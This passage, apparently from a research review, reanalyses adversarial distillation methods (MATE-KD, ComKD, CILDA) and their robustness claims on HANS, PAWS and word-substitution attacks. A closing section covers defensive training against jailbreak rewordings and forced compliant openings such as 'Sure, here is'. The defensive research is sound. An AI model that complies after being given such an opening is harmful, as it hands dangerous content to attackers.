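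Li and colleagues' accuracy and F1 scores imply, by the same calculation as before, that MATE-KD recognised only about 17% of the pairs that look like paraphrases but aren't, compared with 13% for both ComKD and the fine-tuned student and 24% for the teacher. MATE-KD also found slightly more of the true paraphrases than the fine-tuned student did, so it didn't simply answer "no" more often.

ComKD gains surprisingly little on PAWS, given that it uses much the same generator as MATE-KD. Noise is a simpler explanation than ComKD's final phase on the original labels, which could have brought back the word-overlap shortcut. If it had, ComKD should also have done poorly on HANS, where it has the highest score of any student. With the same kinds of teacher and student, Kamalloo and colleagues found that plain distillation lowered the PAWS score by 3.2 points, whereas in the table above it raises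 the score by 1.8. Differences between runs and training recipes can evidently be larger than the effect of the generator.

The gains are smaller on IMDB than on SST-2, the training task. MATE-KD beat plain distillation by 1.6 points on SST-2 and 1.0 on IMDB, and CILDA beat it by 2.2 and 1.2. The IMDB scores are also puzzlingly low. Kamalloo and colleagues' student scored 90.2% after training on SST-2's labels alone, which is higher than the RoBERTa-large teacher's 88.9% here. A tighter limit on how much of each long review the models read may explain this. The change in setup moved the IMDB score by more than six points, compared with about one point from the generator.

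### Whether the gains come from spurious patterns

Rashid and colleagues conclude from their HANS and PAWS results that MATE-KD's improvements "are not due to learning spurious correlations and biases in the dataset". The results do count against one such explanation, that MATE-KD raised its MNLI score by relying more heavily on word overlap. In that case, its HANS score should have fallen, but it rose.

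That conclusion is much narrower than the papers'. The improved students still take the shortcut most of the time. The earlier estimate for pairs where the shortcut fails gives accuracies of about 20% for plain distillation, 35% for MATE-KD (or 29% with the lower score), 38% for CILDA, 39% for ComKD and 58% for the teacher. None of the papers reports accuracy on these pairs separately, so the students may simply answer "entailment" less often. That can raise the overall score if a student was already a little less confident where the shortcut fails.

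A better test is whether the students improved more on HANS than their improvement on MNLI would lead one to expect. The share of the gap to the teacher gives a rough common scale. The shares measured from plain distillation use the scores in Haidar and colleagues, and those measured from the labels-only student use the scores in Li and colleagues:

| Method | Measured from | Gap closed on MNLI | Gap closed on HANS |
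|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing-KD | Plain distillation | 20% | 12% |
| MATE-KD | Plain distillation | 28% | 40% |
| CILDA | Plain distillation | 44% | 48% |
| Annealing-KD | Labels only | 11% | 13% |
| MATE-KD | Labels only | 39% | 26% |
| ComKD | Labels only | 53% | 51% |

The two columns are very similar. A student that closes half the gap on MNLI also closes about half the gap on HANS, and the HANS gain looks larger only because the gap there is three times as wide. Annealing-KD, which generates no examples, also fits this pattern. Only MATE-KD departs from it by much, and it does so in opposite directions in the two sets of results.

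So the students may have copied their teacher's better behaviour on HANS because they became more like it in general. Haidar and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that the distance between teacher and student outputs on the GLUE development sets was largest after plain distillation and smallest after CILDA. MNLI accuracy doesn't fully determine HANS scores, since the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues had nearly the same MNLI accuracy but very different HANS scores. Still, the students' results don't clearly show a HANS gain beyond what their better MNLI scores would suggest.

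The types of error that students make on ordinary MNLI pairs tell a similar story. Li and colleagues report precision and recall for each label, with BERT-base as teacher. From these, it follows that for every 100 true entailments in the data, the fine-tuned student wrongly answered "entailment" on about 13 other pairs, MATE-KD on 12, Annealing-KD on 11 and ComKD on 9. Wrongly answering "entailment" is exactly the mistake that HANS exposes. If MATE-KD were specifically curing that mistake, it should have done better here than Annealing-KD. (Most of these errors presumably have nothing to do with word overlap, and the HANS scores are for the RoBERTa models, so this is only a hint.)

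MNLI also has shortcuts that HANS doesn't test, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Li and colleagues argue that augmentation makes students less easily confused by negation, because MATE-KD and ComKD are right 86% of the time when they answer "contradiction", compared with 82% for the fine-tuned student and 85% for Annealing-KD. But they didn't separate the pairs that contain negative words from those that don't, so the improvement could have another cause. SNLI-hard would have tested such clues more directly.

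### Word-substitution attacks

Li and colleagues also ran MATE-KD and ComKD on their pooled TextFooler test, which combines attacked inputs from all the models compared. The scores below are accuracies, except for MRPC, which uses F1, and CoLA, which uses a correlation that is 0 for random guessing. These are the results with BERT-base as teacher and DistilBERT as student:

| Task | Labels only | Annealing-KD | MATE-KD | ComKD | Teacher |
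|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 24.6 | 25.8 | 35.5 | 39.7 | 39.2 |
| MNLI | 87.3 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 89.8 |
| MRPC | 91.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| QNLI | 87.9 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| RTE | 72.4 | 81.2 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 74.5 |
| SST-2 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Average | 75.9 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.2 |

With RoBERTa-large and DistilRoBERTa, the results were:

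| Task | Labels only | Annealing-KD | MATE-KD | ComKD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 5.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| MNLI | 36.6 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 37.5 | 37.0 |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| QNLI | 90.8 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| QQP | 86.2 | 87.9 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 69.7 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 71.5 | 77.4 |
| SST-2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Average | 65.8 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 70.7 |

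On average, MATE-KD beats the fine-tuned student by 3.3 points in the BERT setting and 1.3 in the RoBERTa setting, and ComKD beats it by 4.0 and 1.7. Plain distillation is missing from both tables, so these gains include whatever the teacher contributes without any new text. Annealing-KD is the closest substitute, and MATE-KD's lead over it is only 0.8 and 0.9 points. (The paper's text has both students outscoring the teacher in the BERT setting, but on average neither did.)

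In the BERT setting, that lead comes entirely from CoLA. Averaged over the other six tasks, Annealing-KD, which uses no generated text, scores 87.2, the teacher 87.0, ComKD 86.6 and MATE-KD 86.5. CoLA also suits this kind of attack poorly, because a clumsy synonym can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable while its label in the pool stays the same.

A labelling mistake probably explains the suspiciously uniform MNLI row in the RoBERTa setting. In one example from the paper, the first sentence is "Pretty good newspaper uh", and the second adds that the comics section is the speaker's favourite. All five models answered "neutral", which is plainly correct, but the listed label is "entailment". In three other examples labelled "entailment", the second sentence also seems to add information, and most of the models again answered "neutral". If "neutral" and "entailment" were swapped throughout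 the pool, a good model would be marked correct mainly on contradictions, which are about a third of the pairs. Five published examples can't prove this, but the row shouldn't count as evidence about robustness.

Without CoLA and MNLI, the RoBERTa averages are 83.8 for the fine-tuned student, 84.8 for Annealing-KD, 85.3 for MATE-KD, 86.0 for ComKD and 88.7 for the teacher. The ranking stays the same, but MATE-KD's advantage over Annealing-KD shrinks to about half a point.

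MATE-KD and ComKD improve most consistently on QNLI and SST-2, where both beat the fine-tuned student by one to three points in both settings. Both also improve on MRPC, though MATE-KD gains only 0.3 points in the BERT setting. On QQP, ComKD improves in both settings, while MATE-KD loses 0.6 points in one and gains 1.0 in the other. On RTE, Annealing-KD beats both methods in both settings, although it scores lower than they do on ordinary RTE pairs. The RTE figures are especially noisy, because many of the pool's 1,000 or 1,200 items must be different alterations of the same 277 development pairs.

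Li and colleagues observe that the students' ranking under attack is consistent with their ranking on GLUE. This makes it doubtful that robustness improved separately from ordinary accuracy. On the unaltered versions of the same seven tasks, MATE-KD and ComKD beat the fine-tuned student by 4.0 and 4.1 points in the BERT setting, slightly more than under attack. In the RoBERTa setting, they beat it by about 4 and 5 points, roughly three times their gains under attack, although the faulty MNLI row exaggerates that difference.

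The pool is a weak attack on most tasks, not only on MNLI, which helps explain the matching ranks. BERT-base also does better on the altered text for MRPC and RTE, and about the same on QNLI (91.1 against 91.5). SST-2 is the only task where synonyms clearly lower scores and which is less affected by the labelling problem in CoLA. With the RoBERTa models, Annealing-KD, MATE-KD and ComKD all score about 11 points lower on the SST-2 pool than on the ordinary development set, and the teacher scores about 9 points lower. Generated text raised the students' scores on both sets but didn't reduce the drop between them.

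### Replications and larger students

No independent group appears to have published a replication of MATE-KD, ComKD or CILDA, and no one seems to have repeated the experiments in 2025 or 2026 with a student of several billion parameters. A modern version of the experiments would need some redesign, because families of generative models rarely include a masked language model that could serve as MATE-KD's generator. Du and colleagues remarked that very few model compression studies examine out-of-distribution data.

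The closest recent work is *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a classifier on between none and nearly all of the MNLI training pairs, then continued training on up to 73,080 more pairs. These were either real MNLI pairs or pairs that another copy of Llama-2-7B had written to fit a given label. The study tests generated data in general rather than adversarial distillation, because no teacher relabeled the new pairs and the method did not search for hard ones.

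When the classifier had been trained on little MNLI data, a large enough set of generated pairs raised its MNLI accuracy about as much as real pairs did. On HANS, though, real pairs helped more, or did less harm, than generated ones in most settings. Zhang and Pavlick had expected generated data to raise MNLI scores but lower HANS scores. They found that pattern clearly at only one of six starting points, the classifier first trained on 20,000 pairs.

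The generator reproduced MNLI's word-overlap shortcut almost exactly. Among pairs whose second sentence uses only words from the first, about 90% are entailments in the MNLI training data and about 92% in the generated data. When generated pairs were selected so that all entailments and no other pairs had this overlap, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS overlap pairs where the correct answer is not entailment.

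Adding generated pairs therefore doesn't reliably raise HANS scores on its own, at least when the labels come from the generator's prompt. If the same is true of small students, MATE-KD's gain on HANS must depend not only on the amount of new text but also on either the teacher's soft labels or the search for examples on which the teacher and student disagree.

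## Whether the difficulty of the examples is what helps

MATE-KD gives the student new text that is deliberately hard, so its gains could come from the extra text or from its difficulty. To separate the two, Rashid and colleagues repeated the method on four tasks without training the generator, which left it an ordinary pre-trained language model that fills the blanks with plausible words. The student still gets one altered copy of each example with the teacher's soft label, but the new words are not chosen to make the student and teacher disagree.

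| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 92.5 | 91.6 | 84.1 | 71.1 |
| Generator without adversarial training | 93.1 | 91.8 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| Generator with adversarial training | 94.1 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 75.0 |
| Share of the gain from adversarial training | 63% | 33% | 29% | 26% |

MATE-KD beats plain distillation by an average of 1.9 points on these tasks, and adversarial training accounts for 0.65 of those points, or about 35%. SST-2 is the only task where adversarial training contributes more than half of the gain.

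TinyBERT's word replacement, which swaps random words for similar ones, helps to break down the rest. Plain distillation averages 84.8 on the four tasks, word replacement 85.5, the untrained generator 86.1 and the full method 86.7. So altering the text at all, choosing words that fit the sentence and choosing words that cause disagreement each seem to add roughly 0.6 points. (This is a little crude, because the TinyBERT copies were made once, before training, while the generator keeps producing new ones.)

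How much adversarial training contributes is the least certain part. One point of accuracy is about nine sentences on SST-2 and three sentence pairs on RTE. On MNLI, the 100 BERT models that differed only in random seed covered a range of 1.2 points, so a half-point difference between two students could easily be luck. All four differences do favour adversarial training, which would happen about one time in sixteen if it had no effect.

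None of this concerns robustness, because Rashid and colleagues tested only the full method on HANS and PAWS, although they had the other students and could have tested them too. If adversarial training accounted for the same share of MATE-KD's gain on HANS as on MNLI, it would explain about 2.3 of the 7.7 points gained on HANS, which is within the noise of a comparison between single runs. The nearest published evidence is from Kamalloo and colleagues, who compared using only the hardest rewrites with using all eight. Selecting the hardest added about half a point on average over nine out-of-distribution tests.

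### New genres and repeated mistakes

Stacey and Rei tested new text and hard examples separately, without an adversarial generator. Their student models trained on SNLI, where the first sentence of every pair is a photo caption.

For new text, they used the GPT-3 pairs described earlier, which imitate magazine articles, travel guides, fiction and government documents. They call this domain-targeted augmentation. The prompts describe the genre but include no examples of it, and don't depend on what the student gets wrong. All the generated data in the paper cost about $100.

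For hard examples, they repeated the student's mistakes on SNLI six times each, which adds no new text. Many of the repeated pairs should be minority examples, which contradict a misleading pattern common in the dataset, so they call the method distilled minority upsampling. With BERT as the teacher and TinyBERT as the student, the average scores over ten runs were:

| Training | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | MNLI-matched | MNLI-mismatched |
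|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 80.3 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| With 47,955 pairs in new genres | 80.5 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| With mistakes repeated | 80.3 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| With both | 80.4 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

Each method helps with one kind of shift and does little or nothing for the other. MNLI covers subjects and styles that captions don't, such as those of letters and speeches. Repeating SNLI pairs can't teach the student these, and it makes the student even more specialised in captions. SNLI-hard is drawn from SNLI, so its text is familiar, and the student fails there because it relies on clues in the wording. To unlearn them, it needs more pairs in which those clues point to the wrong answer. GPT-3's pairs probably don't provide many, because a model asked for a contradiction often uses "not" or "nobody", as crowdworkers do.

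The word-overlap shortcut in MNLI illustrates the effect of repetition. Among the training pairs with full overlap, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not, so always answering "entailment" is right 89% of the time. If the student gets all 261 wrong and sees each of them six times, the shortcut is right only 58% of the time.

The student relies less on the clues, but it also loses some accuracy where the clues were right. The overall SNLI test score doesn't show this loss. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of that test set, and accuracy on it rose by 5.9 points while the overall score stayed the same, so accuracy on the other two thirds must have fallen by about 3 points.

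A student trained with both methods keeps the whole gain on SNLI-hard and a little over half of the gain on MNLI-mismatched. The two sources of data evidently don't interfere much, which fits the idea that they fix different problems.

The genre pairs also helped with genres they didn't target. Stacey and Rei generated text for four of the five genres in MNLI-matched and none of those in MNLI-mismatched, yet accuracy rose by 1.4 points on the first and 2.2 on the second. Even if the fifth matched genre gained nothing, the four targeted ones would have gained only about 1.7 points on average. In the other two pairings of a stronger teacher with a student of BERT's size or smaller, the targeted genres showed no advantage either. So the benefit seems to come from showing the student something other than captions, and the particular genres may not matter much. The paper doesn't include a control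 with 48,000 extra generated pairs in the style of SNLI, which would have tested this. It does include the reverse experiment, where adding 47,898 generated pairs in the style of SNLI to the MNLI training data raised accuracy on the SNLI test set from 55.9% to 57.9% and on SNLI-hard by only 0.2 points.

Repeating mistakes provides better evidence that difficulty matters, and that the examples have to be difficult for the student. When Stacey and Rei instead repeated the training examples that the teacher had misclassified, the student scored 60.9% on SNLI-hard, less than a point above plain distillation. However, TinyBERT, the student, makes far more mistakes than BERT, the teacher. If TinyBERT misclassified a fifth of the training pairs, as it did on the test set, the repeated pairs would make up about 60% of its training. In the other run, BERT's mistakes would make up less than 40%, and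 a larger share of them probably have wrong or doubtful labels. The comparison would have been fairer if both runs had repeated the same number of pairs.

The gain also depends on having a weak student. With DeBERTa as the teacher and BERT as the student, repeating the training examples the student got wrong raised accuracy on SNLI-hard only from 81.3% to 81.6%. BERT already gets most SNLI-hard pairs right.

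### Competing with ComKD on HANS

Stacey and Rei also trained a DistilRoBERTa student on MNLI with RoBERTa-large as the teacher, the same setting as MATE-KD and ComKD. They used an ensemble of eight models to find mistakes and label the data, and repeated any example that at least one model got wrong.

For the HANS test, they generated extra sentence pairs with high word overlap. A larger GPT-3 model wrote a short sentence containing a given conjunction, such as "because" or "although". They removed the conjunction, shuffled the remaining words, and asked the model to build a second sentence from them. The model then discarded pairs that were incoherent or whose two sentences meant nearly the same thing. They repeated each of the remaining 4,695 pairs ten times, and the teachers labeled them.

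| Training | Generated pairs | MNLI | HANS | Gap to teacher closed on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 83.8 | 59.9 | 0% |
| Plain distillation | 0 | 84.1 | 61.8 | 11% |
| Mistakes repeated, ensemble | 0 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 36% |
| Word-overlap pairs added, ensemble | 4,695 | 84.3 | 65.1 | 31% |
| Distillation on word-overlap pairs alone, ensemble | 4,695 | 81.6 | 68.3 | 50% |
| ComKD | about 393,000 | 87.2 | 68.6 | 51% |

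Each gap is measured from the same paper's labels-only student, because the ComKD score comes from Li and colleagues. Their student scored 58.6 and their teacher 78.2, while the teacher here scored 76.6.

Plain distillation adds 1.9 points, which partly fills a gap left by the MATE-KD, CILDA and ComKD papers. If MATE-KD's baseline on HANS was a student trained only on labels, about two points of its 7.7-point gain may be due to distillation.

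Distilling on the word-overlap pairs alone nearly matches ComKD with about 1% of the generated data, but MNLI accuracy is 2.7 points lower than with the mixed version. Using only these pairs is also the least general of these methods, since they were written with HANS in mind. Repeating mistakes wasn't designed around word overlap and requires no generated data, yet it still closes more than a third of the gap.

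The HANS gains of MATE-KD, CILDA and ComKD were about what you would expect from their gains on MNLI. Repeating mistakes added 4.1 points on HANS over plain distillation but only 0.1 on MNLI, so it changed how the student handles overlap without making it better in general. That is much closer to what people usually mean by robustness. Some of the HANS gain may come from the ensemble, because the plain distillation row uses a single teacher, but on SNLI-hard the ensemble added only about half a point to the effect of repeating mistakes.

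### Questions written to fool a model

Outside distillation, several groups have compared adversarial and ordinary data more carefully. In these studies, people write the hard examples while a model answers them live. The studies use no teacher, so their results are evidence about the value of hard examples, not of soft labels.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran the best-controlled study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages while trying to fool BERT, while trying to fool another model, ELECTRA, or with no model present. Everyone saw the same passages and received the same base pay, but those trying to fool a model earned 15 cents extra for each question it got wrong.

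The researchers then built three training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled the model, the first set received those two, the second received a random two of the same five, and the third received a random two of the ordinary questions. Comparing the first two sets shows the effect of actual difficulty, because the same workers wrote the questions in both with the same goal.

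RoBERTa-large gives a clear picture when it trains on 23,100 existing questions plus 11,300 new ones from the BERT experiment. The scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three adversarial test sets and over twelve other question-answering datasets:

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing only | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| With ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |
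| With random questions from the adversarial group | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| With only the questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |

Adding adversarial questions greatly improved results on tests made the same way. On the other datasets, they did no better than ordinary questions, and adding only the ones that fooled BERT left the model worse than adding nothing. When BERT itself was trained, all three additions helped on the twelve datasets, but they ranked in the same order, with ordinary questions best (35.4%) and questions that fooled BERT worst (29.3%).

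One reason is that trying to fool a model makes the questions less varied. BERT was good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus avoided asking for them. Each group's development set has 1,130 questions, and "when" begins 148 of the ordinary ones, 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Bad labels may be another reason. A question with a wrong answer attached will usually count as fooling the model, so errors collect among the questions that fooled BERT, just as teacher errors collect among inputs with high disagreement. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about 20% of the questions.

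*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) reports much better results with generated questions. A language model trained to write questions in the style of an existing human-written adversarial set produced 314,811 of them. RoBERTa-large was trained on these, then on the human-written data. Its F1 score, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose by 2 to 5 points on the adversarial tests. With a further 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages, performance improved on nine of the same twelve datasets. In live trials, people fooled the model 17.6% of the time when it was trained without generated questions, 8.8% with the smaller generated set, and 12.3% with the larger one.

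The baseline in that comparison has no generated questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of more questions. An earlier experiment in the same paper can, because it fixes the number of generated questions at about 87,600. When the generator was trained on human-written adversarial questions, the model trained on its output scored 33.3 on questions written to fool RoBERTa, compared with 22.3 when the generator was trained on ordinary questions. On ordinary SQuAD, however, it scored lower (80.1 against 82.6). Kaushik and colleagues found the same pattern.

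Correcting the generated questions' labels helped everywhere. Bartolo and colleagues had six trained models answer each question, kept or changed its answer according to their votes, and dropped questions on which no two models agreed. F1 then rose from 32.8 to 44.6 on the questions written to fool RoBERTa and from 82.6 to 87.0 on SQuAD. This amounts to labelling by an ensemble of teachers, so much of the improvement attributed to adversarial questions may come from something close to distillation.

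### Twenty rounds of collection

Both of those studies used adversarial questions aimed at fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to keep updating the model, as MATE-KD does.

In one experiment, crowdworkers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs from old books, some implied by the paragraph and some not. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa-large, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa-large that trained on the group's new examples after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences over 20 rounds, and at least three other people checked every label. Researchers separately wrote a test of about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model.

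For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best model. By the end, the best training data came from the group facing the updated model. The model trained on it reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial data gave the better result even though there was slightly less of it after checking (6,911 sentences against 7,684).

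The data was also more varied, with more distinct word pairs, longer sentences, and less similarity between examples. A classifier that saw only the written sentence guessed the label correctly 70% of the time, compared with 75% for ordinary data. Updating the model seems to prevent the narrowing that Kaushik and colleagues observed, because a trick stops earning bonuses once the model has learned it.

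But the benefit didn't extend to HANS or MNLI-mismatched, where all three models scored about the same as the model they had started from. The HANS result is surprising because HANS tests for the word-overlap shortcut, and the adversarial data contained less of it. Part of the benefit was also specific to RoBERTa, the model that people had been trying to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT instead, the adversarial data's lead over ordinary data was 2.7 points, about half its lead with RoBERTa.

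The three studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of data, and Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better in the early rounds. Wallace and colleagues also checked every label and kept the sentences that had failed to fool the model, so their data is more like the random adversarial set than the fooling set. Only Bartolo and colleagues found gains on a wide range of other datasets, but they were also the only ones to compare adding a large amount of data with adding none. In the comparisons that control for the amount of data, hard examples help on adversarial tests or on new questions about the same material, and usually not elsewhere.

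Results from 2026 are more favourable to difficulty, but they come from familiar kinds of test. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) studies generative students that learn from a teacher's feedback on their own answers. With only eight training problems, hard ones worked better than easy, medium or random ones, and matched the full set of 17,000. Using 16 or 64 hard problems brought no further improvement. The main tests are maths benchmarks, so this is good evidence that difficulty makes training efficient, but little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) measures difficulty by the probability a small teacher gives the correct class. It picks examples from a range of difficulty suited to the amount of data the student will get, rather than simply taking the hardest.

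### Shifts that nobody predicted

A good argument for adversarial generation is that it requires less prior knowledge. Genre prompts require some idea of the text the student will encounter, and the word-overlap pairs exist only because McCoy and colleagues had already discovered the shortcut. Someone deploying a student often doesn't know what text it will encounter or which shortcuts it has learned. MATE-KD needs only a teacher and the original training data, and it searches for weaknesses that no one has identified.

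But repeating misclassified examples needs no such knowledge either. Its limitation is that the training data must already contain the counterexamples. MNLI has 261 pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut. If a dataset had none, there would be nothing to repeat, but a generator could in principle write them. This seems to be the strongest argument for using a generator.

MATE-KD's generator needs no description of the shift, but in practice it tends to make small changes of wording rather than introduce new subjects or sentence structures. It keeps about 70% of each sentence, so it is unlikely to turn a caption into a government report. It will also rarely produce the kind of pair that HANS contains. To swap "doctors" and "lawyer" in one sentence, the procedure has to mask both words, which happens 9% of the time, and the generator then has to put exactly the right word in each blank.

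We may also need to know less in advance about which genres will matter than it appears, since the genre prompts helped at least as much with genres that Stacey and Rei hadn't targeted. One could ask a current language model for fifty kinds of text without knowing which will matter. I expect this would compete strongly with adversarial generation on new subjects, though it would probably do little to reduce reliance on shortcuts.

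### An experiment that would settle it

The cheapest useful step is to repeat the MATE-KD ablation and run HANS and PAWS on every student. A fuller version would train DistilRoBERTa on MNLI in five ways, with the same teacher and the same number of updates:

- plain distillation
- masked text filled in by the untrained generator
- masked text filled in by a generator trained to raise disagreement
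- masked text filled in by a generator trained to lower disagreement
- plain distillation with the student's mistakes repeated

The three generators should receive the same masks and be barred from restoring the original words, because the one trained to lower disagreement could otherwise copy the training data. The experimenters should also measure the average disagreement on each set of text, to confirm that the difficulty differs, and have people label a sample to see how often the teacher is right. If the adversarial text is less fluent as well as harder, they could instead draw many fillings from the untrained generator and select those with the highest disagreement, those with the lowest, and a random set.

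The tests should include HANS, with its two halves reported separately, and data from another source. A second round of training on SNLI would allow tests on SNLI-hard and MNLI-mismatched, where scores respond to different kinds of training data. Repeating the experiment with a small fraction of the training set would also be worthwhile, since *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* finds that distillation helps most when data is scarce.

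A real effect could be small. If adversarial training raises the HANS score by 2.3 points, twenty runs per method would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.7 to 1 point, which is low enough to detect the effect most of the time. Each run takes little compute, because Rashid and colleagues trained their models on a single GPU.

Even a clear gain on HANS would need to be compared with the gain on MNLI. The student's gap to the teacher is about three times as wide on HANS, so a gain of 0.5 points on MNLI already predicts a gain of about 1.5 points on HANS. Difficulty would explain the added robustness if HANS accuracy rose steadily from the easy text to the hard text, and by more than the MNLI gain predicts. If the hard text and the untrained generator's text gave the same result, the adversarial step would be unnecessary for robustness, and ordinary rewrites with the teacher's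 soft labels would work as well with less compute.

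## Distillation on adversarial prompts for refusal

Teaching a chatbot to refuse disguised harmful requests is harder than teaching a classifier its labels. One soft label covers every answer a classifier can give for an input, but a chatbot writes its reply token by token and can still refuse after starting to comply.

### Why a fixed refusal is a weak target

Adversarial training for chatbots usually pairs each reworded request with a fixed refusal and trains the model to predict each word of that refusal from the words before it. The model gets no direct training on how to continue a reply that has started differently, for example with "Sure, here is".

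Suppose a model under attack starts with a refusal 95% of the time and with a compliant phrase 5% of the time. If it never switches to refusing after a compliant start, it gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, or 100% of the time when the attacker supplies a compliant opening. If it switches after 80% of compliant starts, these figures fall to 1% and 20%. A test without forced openings would show only the smaller drop, from 5% to 1%.

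*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) examines a model trained with Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a method published earlier the same year. DAT trains on a wide range of attacks but still uses a refusal target. In 100,000 replies to harmful requests, the model gave the same reply 99.7% of the time. Training had made that refusal more likely and other ways of refusing much less likely. When the researchers forced the model to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, it almost never refused outright, and mostly stopped early or repeated itself.

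### On-policy distillation and reverse KL

Distillation on the teacher's text has a similar weakness, because it never trains the student to continue from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the reply, and the teacher computes probabilities for each next token given the student's text so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, including after text the teacher would never have generated.

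The loss is often the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises continuations that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues that this suits safety training, where the student must stop giving bad answers but doesn't need to reproduce every good one.

Its drawback is that it teaches very unlikely behaviour slowly. Suppose the only choice is whether to turn back or continue, and the student and teacher turn back with probabilities $p$ and $q$. The gradients with respect to the student's score for turning back are

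$$\text{forward KL: } p-q \qquad\quad \text{reverse KL: } p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

If the teacher refuses with probability $q=0.8$ and the student with probability $p=0.1$, the gradients of forward and reverse KL with respect to the student's refusal logit have sizes 0.70 and 0.32. With $p=0.001$, the sizes are 0.80 and 0.008, so reverse KL barely changes the student even though the two models disagree more. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) proves that this can happen in general with reverse KL, but not with forward KL. Reverse KL should therefore work best when the student already sometimes refuses.

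The effect on refusal also depends on whether the loss compares the models one token at a time or over whole replies. Strauss and colleagues show that the whole-reply version favours tokens after which the student and teacher agree, even if the teacher would rarely choose those tokens. Their Qwen3-1.7B student trained this way refused nearly all harmless requests, although its Qwen3-8B teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Presumably the models agree closely once a refusal has begun, so refusing is an easy way to lower the loss. The token-level versions avoided this problem.

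### How Adversarial Self-Distillation works

Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) uses the token-level version, with two copies of the same model as teacher and student. Each round works as follows:

1. Several kinds of automated attack reword 100 harmful requests, making about 228,000 attempts. The procedure keeps rewordings that draw a harmful answer from the current model, up to 16 per request and attack.
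2. A frozen copy of the model becomes the teacher. It receives the original request, while the student receives the reworded one. The procedure drops any request that the teacher itself answers harmfully.
3. The student writes four replies to each reworded request it draws. A separate model judges them, and only harmful replies count towards the adversarial loss.
4. The teacher reads the original request followed by the student's reply so far, and gives its probabilities for the next token. The student trains to reduce the reverse KL divergence at every position.
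5. The student also replies to ordinary prompts. Here both copies receive the same prompt, and the same loss discourages the student from changing its behaviour. The researchers call this the benign anchor.
6. The trained student becomes the starting point for the next round's student and teacher, and the attacks begin again.

If $x$ is the original request, $\tilde{x}$ the reworded one and $y_{<t}$ the student's reply before token $t$, the student reduces

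$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t})\,\|\,p^{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The teacher can be the same size as the student because its advantage comes from its input. The model already refuses the plain request, and ASD extends that behaviour to the disguised version. For the Llama model, the researchers also tell the teacher that the request is harmful and instruct it to refuse.

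They prove a limit on how far the student's chance of recovering can differ from the teacher's. If $r$ is the probability of eventually refusing after a given opening, and $K$ is the expected sum of the reverse KL terms over the rest of the reply, then

$$|r_{\text{student}}-r_{\text{teacher}}|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

With $K=0.02$, the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. But over a 256-token reply, an average divergence of only 0.008 per token brings $K$ to about 2, where the limit no longer restricts the difference. The method also helps only if the teacher recovers from the student's unsafe text. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that in similar methods the teacher's guidance collapses late in unsafe replies, because the teacher has to continue from what the student wrote.

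### History

Adversarial training of language models against harmful requests developed quickly from 2024. Mazeika and colleagues trained on attacks that search for words to add to a request, while Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the computation needed by attacking the embeddings instead. Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activations, and Circuit Breakers redirects the activations linked to harmful output. In 2025, Qi and colleagues showed that safety training can affect mainly the first few tokens of a reply, and trained models to recover from fixed harmful openings. ASD instead trains on harmful replies that the current model writes.

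### Attack success and harmless requests

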